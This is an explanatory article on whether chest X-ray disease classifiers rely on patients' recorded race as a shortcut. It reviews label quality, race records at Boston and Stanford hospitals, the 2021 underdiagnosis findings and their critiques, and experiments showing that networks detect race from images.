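# Race as a Shortcut in Chest X-ray Classifiers: Whether Disease Predictions Depend on a Patient's Recorded Race

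## What the classifiers do, how race is recorded, and what a shortcut is

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability for each finding on a list, such as pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) or an enlarged heart. Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn from large archives of past X-rays. Researchers reported in 2021 that such models missed disease more often in Black patients than in White patients. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that a network can tell a patient's recorded race from the image alone, a task that radiologists generally regard as impossible. Researchers still dispute whether the ability to detect race explains the difference in missed disease.

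### From image to probability

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe the usual build. The image passes through a long stack of layers, the encoder, which turns the pixels into a list of numbers called a feature vector. In DenseNet-121, the network that Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, picked after trying four, the vector has 1,024 entries. A prediction layer then multiplies each feature z by a weight w, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

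s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄z₁₀₂₄ + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here b is a constant and p is the probability of the finding. Each finding has its own weights, but all findings share the same features. Training adjusts the encoder and the weights together until the probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. The features have no names, so nobody can look up whether entry 312 stands for fluid, race or a mixture of many things. Researchers therefore have to test indirectly what a model uses.

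More recent work often keeps the encoder fixed. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built their chest X-ray models on nine public encoders, six of them designed for general images, and trained only the prediction layer.

Software extracted the labels from reports that radiologists wrote during ordinary care. The program of Irvin and colleagues first searches a report's summary for phrases on a list that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. For example, it classifies "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain. Finally, it combines the mentions into one value for each of 14 labels: twelve pathologies, Support Devices and No Finding. It assigns No Finding if no pathology is classified as positive or uncertain, so if the radiologist left an X-ray's only disease out of the report,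 the X-ray enters the data as healthy.

Omissions affect the other labels too. In *CheXpert Plus*, an expanded release of the Stanford data, the reports for 40% of images don't mention pleural effusion (calculated from counts in Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024). Lotfinia and colleagues count such images as negative.

Chambon and colleagues compared these labels with two sets of radiologists' annotations, using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of positive labels that are right). The best labels scored 0.93 against radiologists who read the reports but only 0.44 against radiologists who read the images. Some of that drop may be because the reporting radiologist knew things the annotators did not, such as the patient's history. Still, most of this literature counts a prediction as correct when it agrees with a report, which may not match the patient's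 actual condition.

No Finding is among the least accurate labels. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist check 687 reports. The software's labels had an F1 of 0.97 for mentions of pleural effusion but 0.53 for No Finding, and 38% of the reports it marked No Finding were correctly labeled. The sample deliberately overrepresented disease and held 30 true cases of No Finding, so the share of correct No Finding labels is probably higher across the whole dataset.

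### Two hospitals and their race fields

Most of the evidence on race comes from two datasets. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images of emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, from 2011 to 2016. CheXpert holds 224,316 images of inpatients and outpatients at Stanford Hospital, from 2002 to 2017. Of the six public chest X-ray datasets that Lotfinia and colleagues assembled, only these two include patients' race.

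The Boston and Stanford patients differ in both X-ray findings and racial makeup. A third of the Boston studies are labeled No Finding, compared with 9% at Stanford. Support devices such as tubes or pacemakers appear in 29% of the Boston studies and more than half of the Stanford studies. In the samples of Glocker and colleagues, which include only White, Asian and Black patients, Black patients account for 19% of the images in Boston and 7% at Stanford, while Asian patients account for 4% in Boston and 15% at Stanford.

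The race entry is an administrative record. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, made up of how people identify themselves and how others see them, and warn against confusing it with genetic ancestry. Boston's entries come from the hospital's admissions database. According to the MIMIC documentation, the hospital records demographic details afresh at each admission, so they may change between stays. When a patient has conflicting entries, Lotfinia and colleagues use the most frequent one. Stanford's labels come either from the race field of CheXpert Plus or from a separate release, Stanford AIMI's *CheXpert Demo Data*, which describes them as self-reported.

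Some hospital records of race that are described as self-reported may not come from the patient. *Race, Ethnicity Data Are Important for QI but Sometimes May Be Incorrect* cites earlier research in which about half of emergency department staff said they fill in race and ethnicity by looking at the patient. *Same ER. Same patient. Different visit* (Medical Xpress, 2024) reports that in Michigan, 1.7% of adults and 7% of children who came back to the same emergency provider had a different race or ethnicity on file at different visits. The largest check, *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026), linked the primary care records of 5.86 million Americans to census data and found that the two sources disagreed for 8.0% of patients. Disagreement was lowest for White, Black and Asian patients, the groups that most X-ray studies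 compare, and highest for Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients.

Random errors in recorded race mix the groups together and tend to shrink any difference between them, so they are a poor explanation for a large gap between Black and White patients. Missing entries are harder to rule out as an explanation, because patients without a recorded race may differ from the rest. Gichoya and colleagues found that race was unknown for 15.3% of patients in MIMIC-CXR and 28.2% in CheXpert.

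Each category also covers people with very different origins and health, so an average result for "Asian" or "Black" patients may not hold for any one community within the group. MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database that supplies the race entries, has 33 values in a single field for race and ethnicity. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* reduces them to five groups by keeping the first word of each entry. Hispanic patients make up 8.3% of the emergency visits in that analysis. Gichoya and colleagues left Hispanic patients out of their own study because the datasets record them differently. CheXpert Plus, for instance, puts ethnicity in a separate field. In the test data of Lotfinia and colleagues, all 552 Hispanic or Latino patients come from Boston. Some people fit no category well. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories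 in biomedical research* gives the example of Brazilians in New England, whom different surveys classify differently.

### Measuring errors

A finding counts as present when the model's probability for it is at or above a set value, called the decision threshold. Developers normally use one threshold for all patients. Glocker and colleagues chose theirs so that 20% of all images without a finding would be classified as positive. The table shows invented but realistic counts for 1,000 images and the label No Finding.

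| | Report mentions no disease | Report mentions disease |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls the image No Finding | 225 | 140 |
| Model does not | 75 | 560 |
| Total | 300 | 700 |

Sensitivity is the share of images with the label that the model classifies as positive, here 225 of 300, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of images without the label that it classifies as positive, here 140 of 700, or 20%. Because a positive result on No Finding means "healthy," those 140 images belong to sick patients who would be sent home based on the model's prediction, so the 20% is also the underdiagnosis rate. For a disease label such as effusion, missed cases lower sensitivity instead.

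The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is calculated without a threshold. It is the chance that, when one image is drawn at random from each column of the table, the image without disease has the higher No Finding score. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures only how well the model ranks images. If every score in one group of patients rose by the same amount, the AUROC within that group would not change, but more of its images, healthy and sick alike, would cross the shared threshold. Two groups can therefore have equal AUROCs and very different underdiagnosis rates.

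### Encoding, dependence and unequal errors

Arguments about race in these models often run together three separate claims.

- **Encoding:** a probe, meaning a small classifier trained on the model's frozen features, can predict recorded race.
- **Dependence:** the disease prediction changes when someone changes or removes the racial information in the image or the features.
- **Subgroup gap:** the model's performance or error rates differ between race groups.

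Showing that a model encodes race does not by itself show that its predictions depend on race or that such dependence affects patients, but these claims are easy to confuse. Gichoya and colleagues, whose experiments were about detecting race, wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups, which encoding alone does not establish.

To see why, suppose a model has just two features. A White patient's image gives the values 2 and 4, and a Black patient's image gives 4 and 2. Both patients have the same amount of fluid in the chest. If the prediction layer for effusion adds the two features, it gets 6 for each patient, and the diagnosis is the same. A probe that subtracts the second feature from the first gets −2 and 2, so it identifies race without error even though the diagnosis doesn't use race. Glocker and colleagues make the same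 point with colors and shapes, and they compare the probe to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. If the probe finds no race information in the features, the prediction cannot be using it, but if the probe does find some, the prediction may or may not be using it.

A classifier can depend on race and still have equal error rates across groups. Suppose that, for some technical reason, images from one racial group produce effusion scores that are half a point too low. A network that recognizes the group and adds the half point back depends on race, and this correction makes its error rates equal. Removing the racial information from the network would make them unequal.

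Gaps can also appear when a model's predictions do not depend on race. For example, a model might detect 90% of large effusions and 50% of small ones in every race group. Its sensitivity would be 82% in a group where 80% of effusions are large, but 66% in a group where only 40% are. An audit by race group would find a gap of 16 percentage points even though the model uses no information about race. A gap is therefore a reason to look for dependence but cannot establish it. Testing for dependence requires experiments that alter the racial information or hold the mix of patients constant.

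### When race works as a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature the model relies on that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. For example, doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can do well on that label by detecting drains, and then fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues raise the concern that features predictive of race may be easier to extract than signs of disease, so that a network learns any correlation between race and diagnosis in its training data.

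MIMIC-CXR does contain such correlations. In the sample of Glocker and colleagues, 27% of White patients' images carry the label pleural effusion, against 16% of Black patients' images. Now take two patients, one White and one Black, whose X-rays show the same faint signs of fluid. Let the signs have a likelihood ratio of 3 in both groups, meaning that they are three times as common in images with an effusion as in images without one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before seeing the signs by this ratio:

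- White patient: 0.27 / 0.73 × 3 = 1.11, a probability of about 53%.
- Black patient: 0.16 / 0.84 × 3 = 0.57, a probability of about 36%.

A model that ignored race would start from the overall rate of 25% and give both patients a probability of 50%. With a threshold of 50%, the model that infers race flags the White patient but not the Black patient, even though the evidence is the same for both. The Black patient would need signs with a likelihood ratio of nearly 6 to reach 53%.

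Race is not a sign of fluid, so relying on it to predict fluid fits the definition of a shortcut. But doctors routinely use base rates, such as how common a disease is at a patient's age, usually without objection. Whether using race as a prior is equally defensible depends on where the 27% and the 16% come from.

They could reflect true disease rates. In that case, of 100 Black patients with these signs, 36 would have an effusion, and using the race-blind figure of 50% would lead to needless tests for some of the others. Even so, race may be a proxy for other factors, such as age or sex. The Black patients in the Boston sample are on average five years younger than the White patients (61 versus 66), and 60% of their images are of women, compared with 43% for White patients. If age accounts for much of the difference in effusions, a model that relies on race instead of age will underestimate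 the risk for an elderly Black patient.

The rates could also reflect who gets an X-ray. Suppose 27 of 100 patients have an effusion, and 69 more people then come to the emergency department with milder complaints and no effusion. The prevalence falls to 16%, though nobody's health has changed. For a Black patient who arrives with the same complaint as a White patient, the right starting point would still be 27% and the right answer 53%. Repeat imaging also changes the rates, because they count images and doctors may X-ray one persistent effusion many times.

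These patterns vary between hospitals. At Stanford, 41% of White patients and 33% of Black patients have an effusion label, and the same signs would raise the probabilities to 68% and 60%. Being White rather than Black multiplies the odds of an effusion label by 1.9 in Boston but by 1.4 at Stanford, so a network that learned the Boston ratio would apply too large a correction at Stanford.

Biased labels are the worst case. Suppose that effusions are equally common in both groups, at 27%, but radiologists' reports omit four in ten of those in Black patients. The labeled rate for Black patients then drops to 16%. If the omissions are random, a model trained on these labels will learn to give the Black patient a probability of about 31%, when the true probability is 53%. The prevalence figures alone cannot confirm or rule out this hypothetical. An ordinary test would not expose the error either,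 because its labels come from the same kind of report and have the same omissions. The model's low probabilities for Black patients would look accurate. Detecting the error requires labels that do not depend on the original report. Irvin and colleagues had five radiologists label a test set of 500 Stanford studies, but if Black patients make up about 7% of that set, as they do of Stanford's images, only about 35 studies would be available for this check.

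## The 2021 finding of missed disease in Black patients and the dispute over its cause

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that chest X-ray classifiers labeled sick Black patients as healthy more often than sick White patients. They were concerned with triage, where software sorts X-rays before a doctor sees them. A patient flagged with the wrong disease still sees a doctor, who can correct the mistake, but a patient flagged as healthy may wait a long time. The researchers therefore counted false positives for the "No Finding" label rather than errors on any single disease.

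### The study and its forerunner

The study used the Boston and Stanford datasets and a third, ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on each dataset and on all three combined. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They used one threshold for all patients, chosen to maximize the F1 score. The models did not receive patients' race as an input.

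Only the Boston data include race and insurance, so the finding about Black patients comes from one hospital. About 100,000 Boston images have neither entry because the patients visited only the emergency department. The race comparison therefore leaves out many of the milder cases that triage software would handle.

In Boston, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates at Stanford, but in the NIH data the highest rates were for men and people over 80. The NIH Clinical Center admits only patients whose illness its researchers are studying, and its test set had just 37 No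 Finding images from people over 80.

The Boston groups with more underdiagnosis had less of the opposite error, in which the model predicts disease where the report mentions none. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the model was selectively underdiagnosing these groups, since a model that was simply less accurate for them would make both errors more often. The pattern is evidence against random noise, but a shared threshold also produces it whenever one group's No Finding scores are higher both for patients with disease and for those without.

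The models may have seen too few patients from the affected groups, a possibility the same team had examined a year earlier. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared sensitivity across groups for each label. In the Boston data, the gap in sensitivity between the best and worst race groups averaged 23 percentage points across labels, ranging from 12 for No Finding to 44 for pneumonia. Sensitivity was most often highest for White patients and lowest for Hispanic patients. Some of that spread is probably noise, because only about 100 test images came from Native American patients.

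They then checked whether each group did better on the diseases for which it supplied a larger share of the cases. The correlation was statistically significant for only 6 of 33 groups, and "Other" was the only race group among them. They concluded that adding patients from a group may not fix its gap. However, each correlation used at most 14 labels, and because of the number of tests, only very strong correlations (about 0.77 or more) could be significant. Most of the correlations were positive, so group size may matter more than the six significant results suggest.

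### Equal ranking, unequal errors

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 study, trained new No Finding models on the Boston images for *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022). At a fixed threshold, Black patients again had a higher underdiagnosis rate than White patients, and sensitivity for No Finding was also higher. But the two groups did not differ significantly in AUROC or in calibration error, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the share of images with the label. Judged by the labels, the models ranked Black patients' images about as well as White patients', and a score of 60% meant about the same thing in both groups.

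When No Finding is more common in one group, a model can be equally reliable for both groups and still have unequal underdiagnosis rates. Let p be the share of a group's images labeled No Finding, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of the images called No Finding that have the label. Then:

underdiagnosis rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

In the Boston sample of Glocker and colleagues, 29% of White patients and 38% of Black patients are labeled "no finding". If a classifier predicts that label with 75% sensitivity and 60% positive predictive value (PPV) in both groups, the underdiagnosis rates are 20% for White patients and 31% for Black patients. Equal underdiagnosis rates would require sensitivity or PPV to differ between the groups.

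Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge this constraint, and which groups appear worse off in their results depends on the measure. The model labeled a larger share of sick women than of sick men as healthy. Yet among the patients it labeled healthy, a smaller share of the women than of the men were sick. The same reversal appeared between younger and older patients.

### The objections of 2022

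*Nature Medicine*, which had published the study, ran two critical letters in 2022. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the study could not separate a biased model from biased data. Patient groups differ in age and in how often they have disease, and their labels may differ in quality. At Stanford, the No Finding label applies to 7% of White women and 9% of Black women over 40, but to 15% of White women and 21% of Black women under 40. They argued that with differences this large, a single threshold will produce unequal error rates. The 2021 study compared race groups only in Boston, where No Finding is also more common among Black patients.

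The prevalence explanation overlaps with the idea that the model uses race. The underdiagnosis rate counts only sick patients, so adding healthy people to a group doesn't change it if the model treats every image alike. Prevalence can raise the rate only if the model adjusts its scores to the group, by recognizing race or something correlated with it. For example, an X-ray might look fairly clear, with features twice as common in images labeled No Finding as in the rest. Starting from the Boston rates, a model that infers race would give No Finding a probability of 55% for a Black patient and 45% for a White patient, so a 50% threshold would lead it to classify only the Black patient as healthy. A model that inferred age instead would give higher No Finding scores to young patients of every race, but Black patients would receive them more often because they are younger on average.

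A different mix of diseases can produce a gap without any such adjustment. In the 2021 study, the sick patients the model classified as healthy had more lung lesions and fewer effusions than sick patients in general. Among the Boston images not labeled No Finding, 38% of those from White patients and 27% of those from Black patients show an effusion (calculated from the counts of Glocker and colleagues). If a model classified 5% of patients with an effusion and 30% of other sick patients as healthy, whatever their race, its underdiagnosis rate would be about 20% for White patients and 23% for Black patients.

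Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, objected that the study had not controlled for confounders, which here are characteristics, such as age, that differ between race groups and also affect the error rate. The 2021 study does address this problem for insurance by leaving out patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people 65 and over, because their results are so hard to separate from the effect of age. For race, it breaks the results down by pairs of characteristics, so Black and White patients can be compared among women, Medicaid patients and people under 20. However, people under 20 make up only 2% of the Boston patients, and the main results include no such comparison for older age groups.

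Age differences between race groups could explain much of the gap. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) applied the same measure to a newer type of model and found that underdiagnosis rates in the Boston data differed by around 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. When Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets to balance the race groups on factors including age and disease prevalence, the race gaps shrank but did not disappear.

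Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a joint reply to both letters. Their 2021 paper had already argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if disease rates are not. A sick Black patient whom the model wrongly labels healthy is harmed, whether or not the error arose because disease is rarer among Black patients. This is a good reason to care about the gap, but it doesn't explain what causes it.

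The two sides disagree less about the cause than their exchange might suggest. The 2021 paper says the disparities probably originate in the data and that the labels may contain doctors' biases. Bernhardt and colleagues say they are not suggesting the models are fair.

The 2021 paper also partly answers the question of label quality. The underdiagnosis rate covers patients whose reports mention disease, so unless the labeling software made a mistake, each error counted is a disease that the radiologist reported and the model missed. Diseases left out of reports cannot directly produce such errors, although training on those reports may have led the model to make them. The paper has no comparable answer on confounding by age.

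The sides also disagree about thresholds. Bernhardt and colleagues say adjusting them can correct gaps caused by prevalence or patient mix. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues agree separate thresholds could equalize underdiagnosis, but warn that this could create large gaps in overdiagnosis. A hospital would also need to know each patient's race, and a reliable threshold is hard to set for a small group such as young Hispanic women.

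### Three ways a dataset can produce the gap

Two of the three authors of the first letter later developed its argument into a general account. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, begin by defining a dataset without bias:

P(label | signs of disease, racial information) = P(label | signs of disease)

In such a dataset, once the signs of disease in an image are known, the patient's race doesn't help predict the label, so a well-trained model would not benefit from using it. Three kinds of difference between groups break this condition, and with each of them, race helps even a perfectly trained model predict the label. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

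| Type | What differs between groups | Example | Remedy if the difference is unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the disease is in the data | More Black patients with mild complaints get an X-ray | Rebalance the data or remove racial information |
| Presentation | How the same disease looks | One group gets X-rays earlier in an illness, when signs are fainter | Collect better data |
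| Annotation | How the same disease is labeled | Reports omit effusions more often in Black patients | Relabel all images by one standard |

A higher underdiagnosis rate in Black patients fits all three. Suppose that, among images with the same faint signs, 55 of 100 from Black patients are labeled No Finding, but only 45 of 100 from White patients. A model that learns this will lean toward calling Black patients healthy. There are three possible explanations:

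- **Prevalence:** 55 of the Black patients really are healthy, because the disease is rarer among the Black patients in the dataset.
- **Presentation:** 55 really are healthy, but because the disease usually looks different in Black patients, so these particular signs are weaker evidence of it.
- **Annotation:** only 45 are healthy, and the reports of the other ten fail to mention their disease.

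The images and labels are the same in each case, but the correct probability of No Finding for a Black patient with these signs is 55% in the first two cases and 45% in the third. Researchers could try to separate prevalence from presentation by checking whether confirmed cases look alike across groups, but unreliable labels undermine that check too.

A remedy for one cause can be useless against another. Giving Black patients' images more weight in training can correct for who gets an X-ray, but if reports omit disease, it also gives more weight to the omissions. Relabeling the images would fix the omissions but change little if the labels were already right. Jones and colleagues doubt that unfair differences in presentation have any general fix apart from better data. They add that a disease that looks different across groups may also be harder to detect in some of them, so unequal accuracy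 does not by itself show that a model is biased.

Jones and colleagues suggest deciding whether a difference needs correcting by asking whether it would persist in an unbiased setting where the model might be used. Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease everywhere, so a model that reads brain scans should use signs of age, and forcing it to ignore them would make it worse. But unequal access to dermatology clinics can make skin cancer look more common in one race group than it is, and a model should not learn that pattern. Researchers cannot distinguish these two situations using the data alone; they also need to know how the patients came to be in the dataset.

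General-purpose corrections have had little success on chest X-rays. Zhang and colleagues tested several training methods meant to equalize error rates across groups or to improve results for the worst-off group. Those that equalized error rates did so by making the model worse for every group. None helped the worst-off group more than balancing the number of images from each group.

### Why a test on biased labels misses the bias

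The 2021 study split each dataset at random into training and test images, so any bias in the labels is present in both. In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 Black patients are sick, but radiologists' reports omit the disease in 70 of the sick patients. The labels therefore show 630 sick patients and 370 healthy ones. The table compares a model that always identifies the patient's true condition with one that always reproduces the label.

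| | Model that matches the truth | Model that matches the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Patients called healthy | 300 | 370 |
| Sick patients called healthy | 0 | 70 |
| Errors found by a test on the labels | 70 | 0 |

The model that sends 70 sick people home gets a perfect score on the test, while the model that makes no mistakes loses points. If reports on White patients omitted nothing, both models would score perfectly for them, so the test would show a race gap only in the accurate model. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that this makes the 2021 result hard to interpret. Trusting the test labels means assuming they are largely correct in every group. The training labels come from the same source, so they would be largely correct too, and the model would have had no label bias to learn.

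All 70 of the accurate model's supposed errors are patients labeled healthy whom it classifies as sick, so it would appear to overdiagnose Black patients. The 2021 study instead found more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis of Black patients. Its result is therefore unlikely to come from a fair model graded against labels with missing diseases. A better explanation is a model that more readily predicts No Finding for Black patients. It could have learned to do so from true differences in disease rates, omissions in the reports, or age.

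### Checking the labels by race

Zhang and colleagues checked directly for label bias. Without seeing the X-rays, a radiologist on the team read 1,200 Boston reports that the software had labeled No Finding, about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnic group. Only 64.1% of the labels were correct. Accuracy did not differ significantly by ethnicity or sex, but it did by age, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80.

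The software therefore makes many mistakes, but this check gives no sign that it makes more of them for Black patients. With about 400 reports per ethnic group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is around seven percentage points, so the check could have missed a modest difference. A larger limitation is that the radiologist checked the labels against the reports. If the radiologist who wrote a report overlooked a disease, the report doesn't mention it, and the label No Finding counts as correct.

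To look for such omissions, Zhang and colleagues examined patients' outcomes in the hospital. If reports missed disease more often in Black patients, Black patients should fare worse than White patients with the same No Finding score. But the model's calibration against deaths in the hospital showed no such difference. The "Other" group stood out, with more deaths and longer stays than other patients with the same scores. The lack of a difference between Black and White patients is weak evidence against label bias affecting Black patients, because deaths and long stays have many causes, and an overlooked early tumor would rarely lead to either within days.

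Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which Black patients in emergency departments were less likely than White patients to get diagnostic imaging, after adjustment for other differences. If doctors wait for clearer symptoms before ordering an X-ray for a Black patient, the Black patients who get one should be sicker on average. The No Finding label would then be less common among them, but in Boston it is more common. This kind of unequal access does not explain the Boston difference and may be hiding part of it.

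In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent method meant to identify the type of bias without new expert readings. They train a small network to compress and reconstruct data from each group, and estimate how many examples it needs to do this well. If it needs very different numbers for two groups with the same label, the label may not mean the same thing in both. In insurance data, the method correctly flagged healthcare costs as a questionable measure of illness, one already known to disadvantage Black patients. For chest X-rays, they used the method to decide which patients' images to add to the training data, which reduced differences in AUROC by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding.

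That makes the method useful for choosing what data to collect, but it cannot settle the dispute over the 2021 result. Two groups with the same label can also differ because the disease looks different in them, even if every label is right. In the insurance data, the researchers could compare costs with the number of chronic conditions, another measure of illness. The Boston X-rays have no comparable second set of labels. To find out whether reports omit more disease in Black patients, radiologists would have to reread the images without seeing the original reports or the patients' recorded race.

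## The 2022 finding that models can read race from an X-ray

A classifier can adjust its scores to a patient's race only if the image contains information about race or something correlated with it. Gichoya and colleagues tested whether X-rays contain this information by training networks to predict recorded race instead of disease. The networks succeeded. The researchers spent most of the paper looking for the cues the networks used, but did not find them.

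### Accuracy within and across hospitals

The researchers added 227,872 chest X-rays from Emory University in Atlanta to the Boston and Stanford datasets. At Emory, 47% of the patients are Black, a far larger share than in Boston or at Stanford. A ResNet-34 network classified the patient in each image as Asian, Black or White. The table gives the AUROC for telling each group from the other two, in that order.

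| Trained on | Tested on Boston | Tested on Stanford | Tested on Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Stanford | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 0.97 / 0.95 |
| Emory | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.99 / 0.99 |

The weakest results are for Asian patients at Emory, who make up under 4% of the patients there.

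The networks also detect race at hospitals they were not trained on, so they can't be relying only on a local clue, such as a marker that one clinic puts on its films. They could still rely on habits that hospitals share. Gichoya and colleagues write that Boston and Stanford imaged all patients with the same processes, "presumably independently of race." *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites later research that weakens this presumption by finding that the X-ray view is a major contributor to race detection.

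Other kinds of image gave weaker results, even though these networks only had to distinguish Black patients from White patients. For chest CT scans, the AUROC was 0.96 within the training dataset and 0.87 to 0.90 on scans from elsewhere. It was about 0.9 for X-rays of the neck and hand, and 0.81 for mammograms. The CT, neck and hand datasets had fewer than 1,000 patients each, but the mammograms came from 27,160 women, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the lowest score.

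### The explanations they tested

One set of tests predicted race from suspected factors alone, without the image. Body-mass index (BMI) gave an AUROC of 0.55 at Stanford. The 14 disease labels gave at most 0.61 in Boston and 0.57 at Stanford. At Emory, a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, while the image networks scored above 0.95.

Other tests kept the image and held a factor such as BMI or age roughly constant. In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) split the Boston patients into four BMI bands and trained a separate network on each. The AUROCs ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, although the 0.98 comes from only eight images of underweight Asian patients. The team did the same with age bands to test whether the networks were picking up the harm that racial disadvantage does to health over a lifetime. If they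 were, race should be easier to detect in older patients, but above age 20 the AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 with no steady rise.

Bone density was another possible explanation, because Black patients have denser bones on average. The researchers capped the brightness of every pixel at 60%, which removes much of the contrast within bone, and trained new networks. For Black patients, these scored 0.96 in Boston and 0.945 at Stanford, so the cap made little or no difference. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether some bone was still distinguishable. They also found that average pixel brightness did not predict race (0.50), but according to Sutariya and Petersen, later work detected race from the full histogram of brightness values.

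The tests on disease are less clear-cut. On No Finding images alone, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.95, about the same as on all images. Many No Finding labels are wrong, so some of these images still show disease, but most of the obvious cases should be gone. However, a summary table in the paper lists an AUROC of only 0.75 for Black patients from a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases. The main text does not discuss this result. Part of the drop may come from a smaller training set, since balancing a dataset often means discarding images. Still, this is the only test in which controlling for a suspected factor greatly reduced the network's accuracy, and it casts doubt on the conclusion that disease explains little.

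### Filtered, shrunken and partial images

The researchers also filtered the Boston images to find out which patterns carry the racial information. A low-pass filter keeps an image's coarse patterns, such as the outline of the chest, and a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones, such as edges and grain. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the blurring was severe, and those trained on high-pass images did so even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. In the preprint, networks given only a narrow band of patterns could tell White patients from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86 near the coarse end and 0.75 at the fine end.

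Shrinking the images lowered the AUROC more gradually, from at least 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels to about 0.79 at 32 × 32 and 0.63 to 0.66 at 4 × 4. A 4 × 4 image shows only the overall brightness of 16 regions, which depends on things like body build, posture and exposure, so at least some of the signal is very crude.

Finally, the researchers divided each image into a 3 × 3 grid. Blacking out any one of the nine patches gave an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.94 for the same type of network on whole images. They then trained networks on a single patch enlarged to full size. The table shows the preprint's results for White patients against the rest.

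| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Even with the best single patch, a model ranks 12 in 100 pairs of patients wrongly, twice as many as with the whole image. Gichoya and colleagues are therefore generous in describing most single patches as almost as good as the whole image.

The network scored 0.85 to 0.87 on images with the lungs removed and 0.68 to 0.74 on images showing only the lungs. These scores probably understate how much information each part holds, because the network was trained only on whole images. The tests with noise and blur probably understate the remaining information for the same reason, since only the test images were altered.

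Together, these experiments make it unlikely that the networks depend on one landmark, but they don't identify the signal. A difference in exposure or image processing affects the whole picture, so it would remain detectable in separate patches, as would a general difference in build.

### How weak cues add up

The paper's abstract states that race detection is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race," but the discussion section says that a combination of the tested features and others could be partly responsible.

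That concession is important, because many weak cues can make a strong one. Suppose that each cue alone has an AUROC of A, that the cues are independent within each race group, and that each follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. The AUROC of n such cues combined is then

AUROC = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(A))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take cues as weak as the Boston disease labels, with A = 0.61. Ten of them reach 0.81, and 54 reach 0.98. With A = 0.70, about 15 are enough. Real cues overlap, so it would take more of them, but a chest X-ray contains a great many measurable features, including the width of the heart, the angle of the shoulder blades and the height of the diaphragm.

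The recorded factors are also much cruder than what the image shows. BMI cannot distinguish muscle from fat, and a label for effusion doesn't say how large the effusion is. The 0.65 at Emory therefore shows that a few entries in a patient's record cannot explain the result, but body build and disease, as they appear in the image, could still contribute substantially. The tests within BMI and age bands are better evidence on whether they do, although each held only one factor constant.

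A more recent study suggests that the cues include signs of medical care and health. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, split equally among White, Asian and Black patients, and selected the images that it classified as White or Asian with more than 95% confidence. They used a system of language and vision models to describe how the two sets differed. The White set had more implanted ports for delivering drugs and more findings such as large hernias. Seven of the top ten differences for the Asian set described normal-looking lungs.

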